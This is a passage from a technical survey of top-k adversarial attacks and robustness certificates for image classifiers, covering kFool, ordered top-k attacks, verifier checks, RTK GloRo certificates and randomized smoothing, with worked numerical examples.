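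Repeating the calculation from this point doesn't help. The image is now 0.5 past a's boundary and 0.5 short of b's, so the signed distances add up to zero and so does the next step. The same thing happens in any linear classifier unless the first step reaches all k boundaries at exactly the same time. In a deep network, the gradients change along the way, which normally gives a new step. If kFool did continue in the same direction here, b would catch up at (−4, −4), at a length of 5.66, or 13% more than necessary. (The published pseudocode never updates the image at which it evaluates the logits. Taken literally, it would repeat the first step and end at (−7, −7), almost twice as far away as necessary.)

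kFool can also choose the wrong rivals. With the extra class d, the two highest-scoring rivals are a and d, whose arrows cancel, leaving no direction to move in. The justification that Tursynbek and colleagues give for their step assumes that the k boundaries have a common point, since an image has far more input numbers than there are boundaries to meet. That is usually true, but it fails when the arrows depend on each other, as they do here.

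### Penalties for the k-th rival

The Carlini–Wagner attack extends to the top k by replacing the margin over the strongest rival with the margin over the k-th strongest. In the small classifier with k = 2, the quantity to minimise becomes

u² + v² + c · max(3 + u, 4 + v, 0).

At the origin only the term 4 + v counts, so an optimiser first lowers v. Once v reaches −1, the two margins are equal and the optimiser has to lower both. If c is at least 14, the minimum is at (−3, −4), which is the exact answer. Unlike kFool, this method can correct its direction as it goes, but it is much slower.

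Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *T_kML-AP*, used a similar penalty for images with several correct labels, such as a photograph of a person with a dog. They sought the smallest perturbation that leaves every correct label scoring no higher than the label ranked k + 1. This condition depends on sorting the scores, which is awkward for gradient methods, so they replaced it with a convex function of the scores that averages over many competing labels.

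It is also less clear what counts as a failure when a picture has several correct labels. If it has two and k = 3, the first formula Hu and colleagues give for a successful attack requires only one of them to leave the top three. The second, which they present as equivalent, requires both to leave. Meeting the first condition can take a much smaller perturbation, so distances for such pictures are comparable only if they were measured under the same condition.

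### How far real images are from top-k failure

Tursynbek and colleagues tested kFool on networks that were already several years old in 2020, so their figures may not apply to newer networks. For each image they divided the l2 length of the perturbation by the length of the image, then averaged the ratios. The table gives the results for versions of both attacks that minimise l∞ size.

| Images and network | k for kFool | kFool | DeepFool |
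|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 3 | 0.6659 | 0.3277 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 3 | 0.0279 | 0.0122 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |

The kFool perturbations were two to two and a half times as large as DeepFool's, but they pushed the original label further down the ranking. On MNIST, DeepFool left the label in the top 2 for every image, while kFool with k = 3 pushed it out of the top 3 for 99.9% of the images. Even so, the label stayed in the top 5 for about 91% of them.

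In a separate comparison on ImageNet with k = 5, a top-k version of Carlini–Wagner found perturbations with an average relative l2 size of 0.0022, compared with 0.0043 for kFool. Carlini–Wagner took 33.3 seconds per image, while kFool took 0.68 seconds. Both succeeded on more than 99.8% of the images.

The 0.0022 is also smaller than DeepFool's 0.0024, although DeepFool only had to change the top label. The true top-1 distance can't be larger than the true top-5 distance, so DeepFool's figure must be well above the smallest possible l2 size, at least partly because that version minimised l∞ size. The ratio of two and a half between kFool and DeepFool compares the sizes of the perturbations the two searches found, and may be far from the ratio between the true distances.

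Adversarial training seems to help here too. Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool with k = 5 on ImageNet networks trained against ordinary top-1 attacks and found that the attack needed larger perturbations. The bound above suggests a possible reason, since D₍ₖ₎ grows if training pushes every rival's boundary further away. But kFool gives only upper bounds on the true top-5 distances, so the result doesn't prove that those distances grew.

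Reza and colleagues give more recent figures, again for an older network, ResNet-50. Their attack uses only the probabilities that the network outputs. It estimates gradients by adding small random patterns to the image, then moves along the boundary of the failure region to search for a point closer to the original image. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images for which the attack pushed the correct label out of the top k within a given l2 distance, using up to 30,000 queries per image.

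| k | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 67.8 | 93.9 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

For most of these pictures, an l2 change of 1 is enough to remove the correct label from the top 4. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about two thirds of a brightness step per number. The attack's success rate falls as k grows partly because the search gets harder. Within a distance of 1, the success rate of an older attack that the team adapted to the same task fell from 76.1% at k = 1 to 30.0% at k = 4, so a stronger attack might flatten the decline further.

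### Where ordinary attacks leave the correct label

Attacks that are better at finding the smallest top-1 perturbation tend to reveal less about the top k, because they often leave the correct label there. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* reports the correct label's rank after several top-1 attacks on ResNet-50. Carlini–Wagner with 30 steps for each value of c left the label in the top 5 for 50.5% of the images. With 1,000 steps, which produced shorter perturbations, the share rose to 87.0%, and the label's average rank was 2.6. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps inside a fixed ball, left the label in the top 5 for only 6.7% of the images, at an average rank of 306.5. Its perturbations were much larger, with an l2 length of about 14, compared with about 0.5 for Carlini–Wagner.

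How far the correct label falls depends on the attack's loss function as well as the size of the perturbation. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) give an example with three classes whose logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the first class is correct. The Carlini–Wagner loss lowers the first logit and raises only the second. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, raises the second about four times as strongly as the third. Both losses change the prediction quickly but do little to raise lower-ranked classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues propose a loss that raises all the wrong classes equally, and they report that it pushes the correct label nearly as far down the ranking as possible.

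The correct label's rank after the attack measures success for every k at once. If the label falls to rank 300 within a distance ε, then Dᵏ(x) is at most ε for every k up to 299. The drop was much smaller on networks other than the one used to build the attack. On those networks, a standard iterative attack pushed the label down to an average rank of only about 15 to 40 out of 1,000.

### One perturbation for many images

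A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes failures when added to most images. Tursynbek and colleagues built one for the top k by going through 10,000 ImageNet images. Whenever an image with the current pattern added still had its original label in the top k, they ran kFool on it, added the result to the pattern, and limited every value in the pattern to a change of at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

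With k = 3, the finished pattern pushed the original label out of the top 3 for 67.2% of 40,000 other pictures on ResNet-18, 73.2% on VGG-16 and 85.5% on MobileNetV2. Universal patterns built with DeepFool did almost as well, at 66.0%, 68.8% and 80.3%, even though DeepFool on single images hardly ever pushes a label below second place. A pattern that has to work on thousands of pictures is much larger than the smallest perturbation for most of them, so it often carries them well past the first boundary.

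The top-3 patterns worked less well on networks they were not built for, with success rates between 15% and 42%.

### Imposing a chosen list

For the ordered top-k attacks mentioned in the last section, let r₁, …, rₖ be the chosen wrong labels in their chosen order. The attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖  subject to  f_r₁ > f_r₂ > … > f_rₖ > every other logit, at x + δ,

with all pixels staying in their permitted range. Any solution also pushes the correct label out of the top k, so its length is an upper bound on Dᵏ(x). Conversely, wherever the correct label has left the top k, some list of k wrong labels has taken its place. Ignoring ties, Dᵏ(x) is therefore the smallest distance over all possible lists. In the small classifier, the attacker can impose either order of a and b just beyond (−3, −4), where all three logits tie, so the order costs nothing extra. With more classes, a badly chosen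 list can cost a great deal.

*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* turns the chosen list of labels into a target set of probabilities. The first label gets a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on, while all other labels get low values that depend on how similar their names are to the chosen ones. The attack then minimises the perturbation's size plus a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the target. On ResNet-50, the perturbation's average l2 length was 1.35 for five random labels, compared with 0.47 for a single random label. The length fell to 0.65 when the five labels were the ones the network already ranked highest after the correct one, and was 1.47 for the five lowest-ranked labels. Much of the perturbation size needed for a random list therefore seems to depend on which labels it contains.

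*QuadAttack* writes the list as a set of linear inequalities. With five classes and the list 2, 3, 1, they are f₂ > f₃, f₃ > f₁, f₁ > f₄ and f₁ > f₅. ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 999 of them. They are linear in the logits but not in the image, because the network lies in between. Its last layer is linear, however, and computes the logits from a list of numbers called features. The attack exploits this in two repeated steps:

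1. Find the feature vector nearest to the current one that satisfies all the inequalities by a small margin. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly.
2. Change the image by one gradient step that brings its features closer to that vector while keeping the perturbation small.

With only 60 steps, this method imposed random ordered lists of ten labels on ResNet-50 in 99.8% of cases, compared with 10.0% for the distillation method. For lists of 20, it succeeded in 25.5% of cases on ResNet-50 and 59.6% on ViT-B, a transformer. The nearest feature vector isn't necessarily the one that needs the smallest change to the image, so the sizes of these perturbations are only upper bounds on the minimum.

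Reza and colleagues also try to impose a chosen set of labels, but in any order. They took the labels from the network's top predictions for another picture. With 40,000 queries and within an l2 distance of 2, they imposed one label on 69.9% of the pictures but a set of four on only 22.0%. Within a distance of 6, the figures were 100% and 81.4%.

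## Top-k proofs from bounds on the network's outputs

The attacks in the last section can show that a label can leave the top k, but not that it will stay there. Proving that it stays requires lower bounds that hold over the whole ball, and ordinary verifiers already compute most of them. To certify a prediction, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin of the predicted class over each other class. The same kind of bound can certify that a label y, such as the correct label of a test image, stays in the top k.

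### Counting the rivals that remain

The simplest method, the pairwise check, leaves the verifier as it is:

1. For every other class j, compute a lower bound on the margin f_y(x′) − fⱼ(x′) over the ball.
2. Count the classes whose bound is zero or negative. The verifier has not ruled these rivals out.
3. Certify that y stays in the top k if the count is less than k.

The check is sound for the same reason as the single-rival bound in the last section. If an input pushed y out of the top k, at least k rivals would rank above it, and the count would include all of them.

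In the small classifier, within l2 distance ε of the origin, the margin of t over a is at least 3 − ε and its margin over b is at least 4 − ε. Between radius 3 and radius 4, only a could overtake t, so t is sure to stay in the top 2. At radius 4, which is the single-rival bound D₍₂₎, the count of possible rivals reaches two and the check fails, although t actually stays in the top 2 up to a distance of 5.

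A program that certifies only the top label can stop as soon as it finds one class that scores higher than that label somewhere in the ball. The pairwise check must continue through the other classes, so a tool that only reports "violated" is not enough.

Tighter bounds on the single margins would not help here. With ε = 4.5, a complete verifier would find a real input where a scores higher than t and another where b scores higher than t. The pairwise check fails because it doesn't test whether a and b can both score higher than t on the same input.

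The loss can be larger with more classes. With the extra class d from the last section, whose logit is −3.5 + u, the pairwise check counts both a and d at radii of 3.5 and above. It therefore certifies nothing beyond 3.5, although the true distance is still 5.

### Testing k rivals together

A joint check takes a group of k rivals, multiplies each margin by a weight that is zero or positive (with at least one positive), and adds up the results. If all k rivals were ahead of y at the same point, every margin would be negative there. With m₁, …, mₖ as the margins of y over the rivals in the group, the group therefore can't push y out of the top k if

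λ₁m₁(x′) + … + λₖmₖ(x′) > 0  for every x′ in the ball.

If the verifier finds suitable weights for every group of k rivals, y stays in the top k. The weights may differ from group to group.

The small classifier has only one group, a and b, with margins 3 + u and 4 + v. Three choices of weights give three different radii:

- Weights 0 and 1 leave only the margin over b, which stays positive up to 4, as in the pairwise check.
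- Weights 1 and 1 give 7 + u + v. This falls by at most √2 per unit of distance, so it stays positive up to 7/√2, or about 4.95.
- Weights 3 and 4 give 25 + 3u + 4v. This falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, so it stays positive up to 5, the exact answer.

On a graph, t leaves the top 2 in the quarter of the plane below and to the left of (−3, −4). Each choice of weights gives a straight line that separates the origin from this region, and the certified radius is the distance from the origin to the line. With weights 3 and 4, the line touches the circle of radius 5 at the region's corner, (−3, −4).

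For every linear classifier, some choice of weights gives the exact answer, because the region where a given group is ahead of y is convex, and a hyperplane can separate a convex region from any ball that doesn't touch it. With the extra class d, equal weights on a and d give (3 + u) + (3.5 − u) = 6.5 at every input, so a and d can never both be ahead of t. The other two groups, a with b and d with b, can't be ahead of t before distances of 5 and 5.32, respectively. The joint check therefore certifies up to 5, while the pairwise check certifies up to 3.5.

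In a deep network the region need not be convex, and suitable weights may not exist. Suppose two rivals' margins are −3 and 1 at one point of the ball, and 1 and −3 at another. A weighted sum is positive at the first point only if the second weight is more than three times the first, and at the second point only if the first weight is more than three times the second. No weights satisfy both conditions, even if the two rivals are never both ahead of y at the same input. Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the ball and choosing new weights for each part. Once every ReLU in a part has a fixed sign, the margins there are linear and the right weights exist.

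### When the bounds are loose

Weighted sums can also tighten the bounds themselves. The roundabout version of the small classifier, which has a hidden layer of four ReLUs, computes the margins over a and b as

3 + ½(p − q + r − s)  and  4 + ½(p − q − r + s).

Their sum is 7 + p − q. The units r and s cancel, so enclosing them between lines no longer loosens the bound. The table gives the radii up to which each check certifies that t is in the top 2, first with exact margins in the l2 norm and then with linear bounds on the roundabout version in the l∞ norm.

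| Check | Exact margins, l2 | Linear bounds, l∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 4 | 2.67 |
| Joint, weights 1 and 1 | 4.95 | 3.5 |
| Joint, weights 3 and 4 | 5 | 3.33 |
| True distance | 5 | 4 |

In the l∞ norm, exact bounds on the single margins would give the true distance of 4 without the joint check, which helps here because the available bounds are not exact. The best weights depend on the verifier. Weights of 3 and 4 are ideal with exact l2 margins, but equal weights do better here. A verifier could search for good weights with gradient methods, as some already do for the slopes of their lines.

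Lipschitz certificates also work with weighted sums, since a weighted sum of margins, like a single margin, is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. For the roundabout classifier, the Lipschitz bound certifies first place up to an l2 radius of 1.5. It certifies a place in the top 2 up to a radius of 2 with the pairwise check and 2.5 with weights 3 and 4. All three radii are half of what exact margins would give, because the bound overstates the steepness of each sum by a factor of 2.

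### The number of groups

Any group that contains a ruled-out rival is already safe, so a verifier can run the pairwise check first and form groups only from the r rivals that remain. There are r!/(k!(r − k)!) such groups. For k = 5, this is 56 groups if eight rivals remain, 15,504 if 20 remain and about 75 million if 100 remain. If all 999 rivals on ImageNet remain, there are 8.2 trillion groups, as mentioned in the last section. Joint checks are therefore practical when the pairwise check narrowly fails, but not when it rules out almost no rivals.

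A mixed-integer program can avoid listing the groups. It uses the encoding by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake described earlier, in which a variable that is 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is on. For top-k membership, one adds a similar variable zⱼ for each rival, with these constraints:

- f_y(x′) − fⱼ(x′) ≤ Mⱼ(1 − zⱼ) for every rival j
- z₁ + z₂ + … ≥ k, summed over all rivals
- x′ lies in the ball

Here Mⱼ is an upper bound on the margin over j across the ball, which interval bounds can supply. The first constraint forces rival j to score at least as high as y when zⱼ is 1, and has no effect when zⱼ is 0. The second constraint requires zⱼ to be 1 for at least k rivals, so they must all score at least as high as y at the same x′. If the solver proves that no x′ satisfies all the constraints, y stays in the top k. If it finds a solution, its x′ is a counterexample unless ties keep y in the top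 k.

In the small classifier with k = 2, both variables must be 1, which forces u ≤ −3 and v ≤ −4. The nearest such point is (−3, −4), at a distance of 5. With k = 1, the solver could set only a to 1 and would return (−3, 0).

The number of extra variables grows only with the number of classes, and the pairwise check can fix many of them at 0 in advance. The problem is still hard in the worst case, because choosing which variables to set to 1 means choosing a group. A solver may discard many groups at once, but it must also handle the choices for the ReLUs, which already limit exact methods to small networks.

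No published verifier seems to run the joint check or its mixed-integer form for top-k membership. Jia and colleagues certify membership using votes under random noise, which the next section covers.

### What existing verifiers have proved

Published work on verifiers has dealt with top-k sets instead. Set invariance is a stricter requirement than membership, but it is simpler to verify because it fails as soon as any label outside the set overtakes any label in it. A verifier therefore needs no joint check and can bound each margin separately. For m classes there are k(m − k) margins. With 1,000 classes and k = 5, that is 4,975, compared with 999 for an ordinary top-1 check.

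Afzal and colleagues express this as a list of inequalities, one per pair, and ask a verifier whether any of them can hold in the ball. (The formula as printed also compares labels on the list with each other. Taken literally, it would reject every image for k above 1, since the first label always outscores the second. The stated number of pairs shows that only labels off the list are meant as challengers.)

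Relaxed top-K robustness, or RTK, requires checking a more complicated condition. A counterexample must violate all K sets, and it can violate each one through any of several pairs. The standard file format for verification problems allows conditions that mix "and" and "or", but Afzal and colleagues note that most verifiers are optimised for conditions that use only one of the two. They therefore build the condition into the network. For example, the sum of ReLU(A) and ReLU(B) is positive exactly when A or B is positive, so a ReLU layer followed by an addition can represent "or". Similar layers handle "and", with a subtraction in between to convert one kind of output into the other. The verifier then only has to check whether one final number can cross a threshold.

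The conversion is sound because a proof about the extended network also proves the original condition. A counterexample may in principle be slightly inaccurate, though none was in the experiments. The experiments tested several kinds of robustness on 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN with the added layers timed out less often than Marabou, whether Marabou used the same layers or received the condition directly. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger problems.

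In one of their examples, a network correctly labels a handwritten 4, but with a probability of only 24%. Changing each pixel by at most 0.05 switches the label to 9, so the prediction is not invariant. The set condition tolerates this switch because the two highest-ranked labels are 4 and 9 both before and after the change.

For RTK, their condition follows the formula printed in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, which allows a different k for each altered input. Their verifier therefore searches for a single input at which all K sets have changed. Proving that no such input exists doesn't give the classifier a set to output, because different inputs may preserve different sets. A user can look for one by running the set-invariance query separately for each k. This takes little extra work if the verifier reuses its bounds, because the sets overlap. With 1,000 classes and K = 5, the five sets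 involve only 4,985 different class pairs.

### The RTK certificate

Leino and Fredrikson certify RTK from the logits alone, by extending the GloRo networks described earlier. Let Kⱼᵢ be a proven Lipschitz constant for the difference between logits j and i. (The double subscript distinguishes it from K, the largest allowed set.) The certificate has three steps:

1. For each label j in the top-k set, compute how far it would stay ahead of every outsider after the worst conceivable change:
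 mᵏⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) − max over i outside Fᵏ(x) of [fᵢ(x) + εKⱼᵢ].
2. Take the smallest of these over the k labels, and call it mᵏ(x). If it is positive, no outsider can overtake any label on the list, so the top-k set is invariant.
3. Take the largest mᵏ(x) for k from 1 to K, and call it m(x). If it is positive, at least one of the sets is invariant.

The network then adds a "reject" output equal to its highest logit minus m(x). This output is the largest exactly when m(x) is negative, in which case the network abstains.

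In the small classifier, the difference between t and a has a constant of 1, as does the difference between t and b. The difference between a and b has a constant of √2, because u and v can change in opposite directions. With ε = 1 and K = 2, the certificate gives the following values.

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (−2.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of t, a, b | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −0.5, −4 |
| m¹, for the set {t} | 2 | −0.5 |
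| m² for label t | 3 | 3 |
| m² for label a | −0.41 | 2.09 |
| m², for the set {t, a} | −0.41 | 2.09 |
| m | 2 | 2.09 |
| Reject output | −2 | −2.09 |
| Certified answer | {t} | {t, a} |

With K = 1, the network must abstain at (−2.5, 0) because m¹ is negative there. Over the whole plane, the ordinary version abstains in a strip along every boundary. The RT2 version (K = 2) abstains only in a patch around (−3, −4), where all three logits are close together. On the boundary between t and a, it can still give the certified answer {t, a} if b's logit is far enough below the other two.

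As with ordinary GloRo networks, the calculation adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the network. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set with an ordinary GloRo network in 0.4 seconds, while certification based on random noise took 36,845 seconds, or about ten hours.

The certificate also works with networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, but the lead it requires depends on which quantity is 1-Lipschitz. Leino and Fredrikson describe a lead of ε as enough, which is true if each difference between two logits is 1-Lipschitz. If only the logit vector as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, two logits can move in opposite directions, and the lead has to exceed √2 · ε. In the small classifier, which is 1-Lipschitz in the second sense, a leads b by 1 at the origin but loses that lead at a distance of 0.71.

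### Training for a choice of sets

Training an RTK network works as it does for an ordinary GloRo network, but the RTK network has more ways to avoid the "reject" output. An ordinary GloRo network must separate the first label from all the others, while an RTK network can separate the first from the second, the second from the third, or any other neighbouring pair down to places K and K + 1. The maximum in the third step selects the set with the largest current margin, and training increases that margin further.

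This choice is hard to put into a loss function by hand, which is one reason Leino and Fredrikson built on GloRo networks. They were unsure how to train for RTK with interval or linear bounds, though they suggested enforcing a margin between the labels ranked k and k + 1. Later work by Afzal and colleagues makes such bounds usable for checking top-k sets, but only on already trained networks.

### Results on three image collections

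*Relaxing Local Robustness* compares ordinary and relaxed GloRo networks on EuroSAT (satellite pictures in ten land-use classes), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). The l2 radius is 0.141. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-100 picture, shifts each color value by about two thirds of a brightness step.

In the table, VRA for the relaxed networks is the RTK version defined earlier, which counts an image if the largest certified set contains the true label. The last column gives top-K accuracy on unaltered images, which is ordinary accuracy when K is 1.

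| Images | K | VRA | Rejection rate | Accuracy, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 1 | 0.749 | 0.204 | 0.862 |
| EuroSAT | 3 | 0.908 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.360 | 0.562 | 0.706 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 0.224 | 0.639 | 0.355 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 0.277 | 0.447 | 0.537 |

For the Tiny-ImageNet baseline, the table uses the VRA of 22.4% and the accuracy of 35.5% that Leino and colleagues reported in the original GloRo paper. *Relaxing Local Robustness* cites that paper but gives 21.0% and 34.6%. The improvement in VRA is therefore 5.3 percentage points over the first baseline or 6.7 over the second.

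The other figures are averages over ten training runs, and the standard deviation of the VRA never exceeds 0.003. The gains on EuroSAT and CIFAR-100, unlike the small gains that Le and Cao questioned, therefore can't be due to the random seed.

EuroSAT benefits most, probably because its labels overlap. Each picture has one label, but a picture labelled "highway" may show a road through fields or past houses. The ordinary network rejected 39% of the highway pictures in the test set. The relaxed network certified 72% of those rejected pictures, often with a set such as "highway, annual crop" or "highway, residential buildings".

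Relaxation doesn't always narrow the gap between a network's accuracy on unaltered images and its VRA. The gap shrinks from 11.3 to 7.9 points on EuroSAT, but it grows from 19.2 to 34.6 points on CIFAR-100 and from 13.1 to 26.0 points on Tiny-ImageNet, because accuracy on unaltered images rises more than VRA on those two datasets.

Part of the reason is that top-5 accuracy always allows five labels, while the certified set may be much smaller. If the true label is in second place and the network can certify only the first label, the image counts towards top-5 accuracy but not towards RTK VRA. This is probably common, since only 24% of the certified CIFAR-100 images had more than one invariant set, compared with 56% on EuroSAT.

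A low rejection rate also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Dividing VRA by the share of images certified gives the proportion of certified answers that are right. On CIFAR-100, this proportion rises from 78% to 82% with the relaxed criterion. On Tiny-ImageNet, it falls from about 60% for the ordinary network to 50% for the relaxed one, so half of the relaxed network's certified sets leave out the true label.

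The experiments didn't measure top-k membership, but their results give lower bounds on certified top-K accuracy, because a true label in an invariant set of at most K labels stays in the top K. For the relaxed networks, this accuracy is at least 90.8% on EuroSAT for K = 3, and at least 36.0% on CIFAR-100 and 27.7% on Tiny-ImageNet for K = 5. The pairwise check might give higher figures and would need only the logits and the constants.

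### The easier demand or the better training

The relaxed networks were trained and scored differently from the ordinary ones. Separating the two effects would require scoring each network under both criteria. *Relaxing Local Robustness* doesn't report this comparison, but it gives enough data for a rough estimate. About 80% of the images that the relaxed networks certified had an invariant top label. On EuroSAT, that is 80% of 92.7%, or about 74% of all test images, compared with 80% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it is about 35%, compared with 36%.

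Under the old criterion, then, the relaxed networks would certify about as many images as the ordinary ones, or slightly fewer. The increase in certified images comes from images where only a set of two or more labels is invariant. It is still unclear whether relaxed training was needed to make those sets invariant or the ordinary networks already had many such sets that nobody counted.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* gives one piece of evidence that training helped, but it is weak. Of the CIFAR-100 images that the ordinary network rejected, 5% (about 3% of the test set) received a guarantee for their top label from the relaxed network. By the estimate above, however, at least as many images must have lost such a guarantee, and two separately trained networks can be expected to differ on some images anyway.

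Some training settings also differed. On EuroSAT, the schedule that balances accuracy against certifiability started at a much higher value for the relaxed network. On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), while the baseline from the GloRo paper trained for 800.

Some rejected images may be stable, because the Lipschitz constants are upper bounds. For the ordinary GloRo network on Tiny-ImageNet, Leino and colleagues proved an upper bound of 12.5 on the global constant and found by search that the true value is at least 5.9. The same kind of search around individual images gave an average lower bound of 0.8 on the local constant. The search may have missed steeper spots, but the result suggests that much of the looseness comes from using one constant for the whole input space. Linear bounds with branch-and-bound could settle some of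 the rejected cases, but would take much more computation per image.

These VRA figures all date from 2021, and no later deterministic figures for RTK seem to exist on the same datasets. Afzal and colleagues report how often their verifier timed out, which can't be compared with VRA. The RTK experiments share a public code base with the original GloRo networks, and Tobler and colleagues later found exploitable flaws in the GloRo reference code. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the RTK results with corrected code.

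## Top-k certificates from Gaussian noise

The bounds in the last section are computed from the network's internal structure, so they work best on small or specially built networks. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and ranks the labels by how often the network chooses them. This ranking can change only slowly as the image changes, regardless of the network's structure.

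The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each number in the image. Let pⱼ be the probability that the original network, or base classifier, gives label j to a noisy copy of x. The smoothed classifier predicts the label with the highest pⱼ, and its top k labels are the k with the highest pⱼ.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, it typically moves a pixel value by half its range. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the noise has an l2 length of about 194, while a common radius to certify is 0.5. But the noise spreads over 150,528 dimensions, and it typically moves the image by only about σ in any single direction, including the attacker's.

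### How fast the votes can shift

When an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the worst case with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. A label loses votes fastest if it wins everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards the other side. A label with probability p therefore keeps at least

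Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, a label with 90% of the votes still has at least 78% after a perturbation of length σ/2. By the same argument, a rival with probability q can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The top label A is safe until its lowest possible probability meets the highest possible probability of the runner-up B. This happens at

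R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The argument covers the worst base classifier with these probabilities, so it holds for every base classifier that has them. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. gave smaller radii for the same method.

The formula is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates described earlier. Cohen and colleagues note a later result that Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) is a Lipschitz function of the image with constant 1/σ. With these values as the scores, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. This bound depends only on the noise level σ, so it doesn't require bounds on the network's layers.

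### Sharing the votes among k rivals

Jia and colleagues extended the radius to top-k membership. Let l be the label to certify. Take its k most probable rivals, and let Sₜ be the t least probable labels among those k, with a combined probability of p(Sₜ). Then l stays in the top k for every perturbation shorter than R, where R solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(Sₜ)) + R/σ) / t.

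The left side is the lowest probability l can fall to. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the weakest of the k rivals, because l leaves the top k only if all k of them overtake it.

The bound is divided by t because each noisy copy votes for only one label. After the perturbation, the t labels in Sₜ together have at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(Sₜ)) + R/σ) of the votes. The smallest share can't be larger than the average, so the weakest label in Sₜ has at most 1/t of that bound. This holds for every t, and the theorem uses the t that gives the lowest result.

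With t = 1, this is the pairwise check from the last section, and larger t correspond to joint checks with equal weights. The ceiling depends only on the rivals' probabilities and rises with them, so the k most probable rivals are always the most dangerous group, and there is no need to check other groups here.

Two examples with k = 2 show when sharing matters. Let r be the radius divided by σ.

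In the first case, l has probability 0.30 and its two strongest rivals have 0.40 and 0.10. There is no top-1 certificate, since l is in second place. To push l out of the top 2, the attacker must also raise the rival at 0.10 above it. The calculation for that rival alone (t = 1) gives r = ½(Φ⁻¹(0.30) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)), or about 0.38. Sharing (t = 2) gives only 0.093, because the stronger rival supplies most of the combined 0.50. The certified r is the larger value, 0.38.

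In the second example, l again has 0.30, and its rivals have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Bounding one rival alone gives r = 0.075, the same as for the top 1, because the two strongest rivals are tied. Bounding those two together raises r to about 0.093. At r = 0.08, for example, l might fall to 0.273 and either of the two might reach 0.276. But their total can be at most 0.532, an average of 0.266, so they can't both pass l.

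If we know nothing about how the remaining votes are divided, the equation has a simple solution:

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(k/(k + 1))).

The second term is zero for k = 1, 0.43 for k = 2, 0.67 for k = 3 and 0.97 for k = 5. A label needs 84% of the votes to be certified at radius σ when k = 1, 63% when k = 3 and 51% when k = 5.

### In what sense the radius is tight

Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone, provided the bounds on the probabilities are consistent with a total of 1. For any perturbation longer than R, they construct a base classifier that has the stated probabilities at x but whose smoothed top k loses l after the perturbation. The proof cuts the space into slices perpendicular to the perturbation and assigns them to different labels, so that the perturbation raises the probabilities of all k rivals above that of l.

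A real network may be arranged differently. In the small classifier, the competing labels a and b lie in different directions. With σ = 2, the labels t, a and b have probabilities of 0.912, 0.066 and 0.022 at the origin. The table compares the smoothed classifier's certified l2 radii with its true radii.

| Guarantee at the origin | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|
| t stays first | 2.86 | 2.98 |
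| t stays in the top 2 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| a stays in the top 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The certified radius falls furthest short of the true radius in the second row, because the probabilities don't show that an attacker must move in two directions at once to raise both a and b. The smoothed classifier's true radii differ slightly from those of the original classifier (3, 5 and 0.71) because smoothing rounds off the corner where the three regions meet.

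For a linear base classifier with two classes, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged and that the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. In their example at the other extreme, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, it returns "yes" for 54% of noisy inputs, and this share grows as the input moves away from 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" everywhere, but the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1.

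### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute the probabilities of a deep network exactly, so the procedure estimates them by sampling. Jia and colleagues certify a label l as follows:

1. Classify n noisy copies of the image and count the votes for each label.
2. Compute a lower bound on the probability of l and an upper bound on that of every rival.
3. For each t from 1 to k, bound the combined probability of the labels in Sₜ by the sum of their upper bounds, or by 1 minus the lower bound for l if that is smaller.
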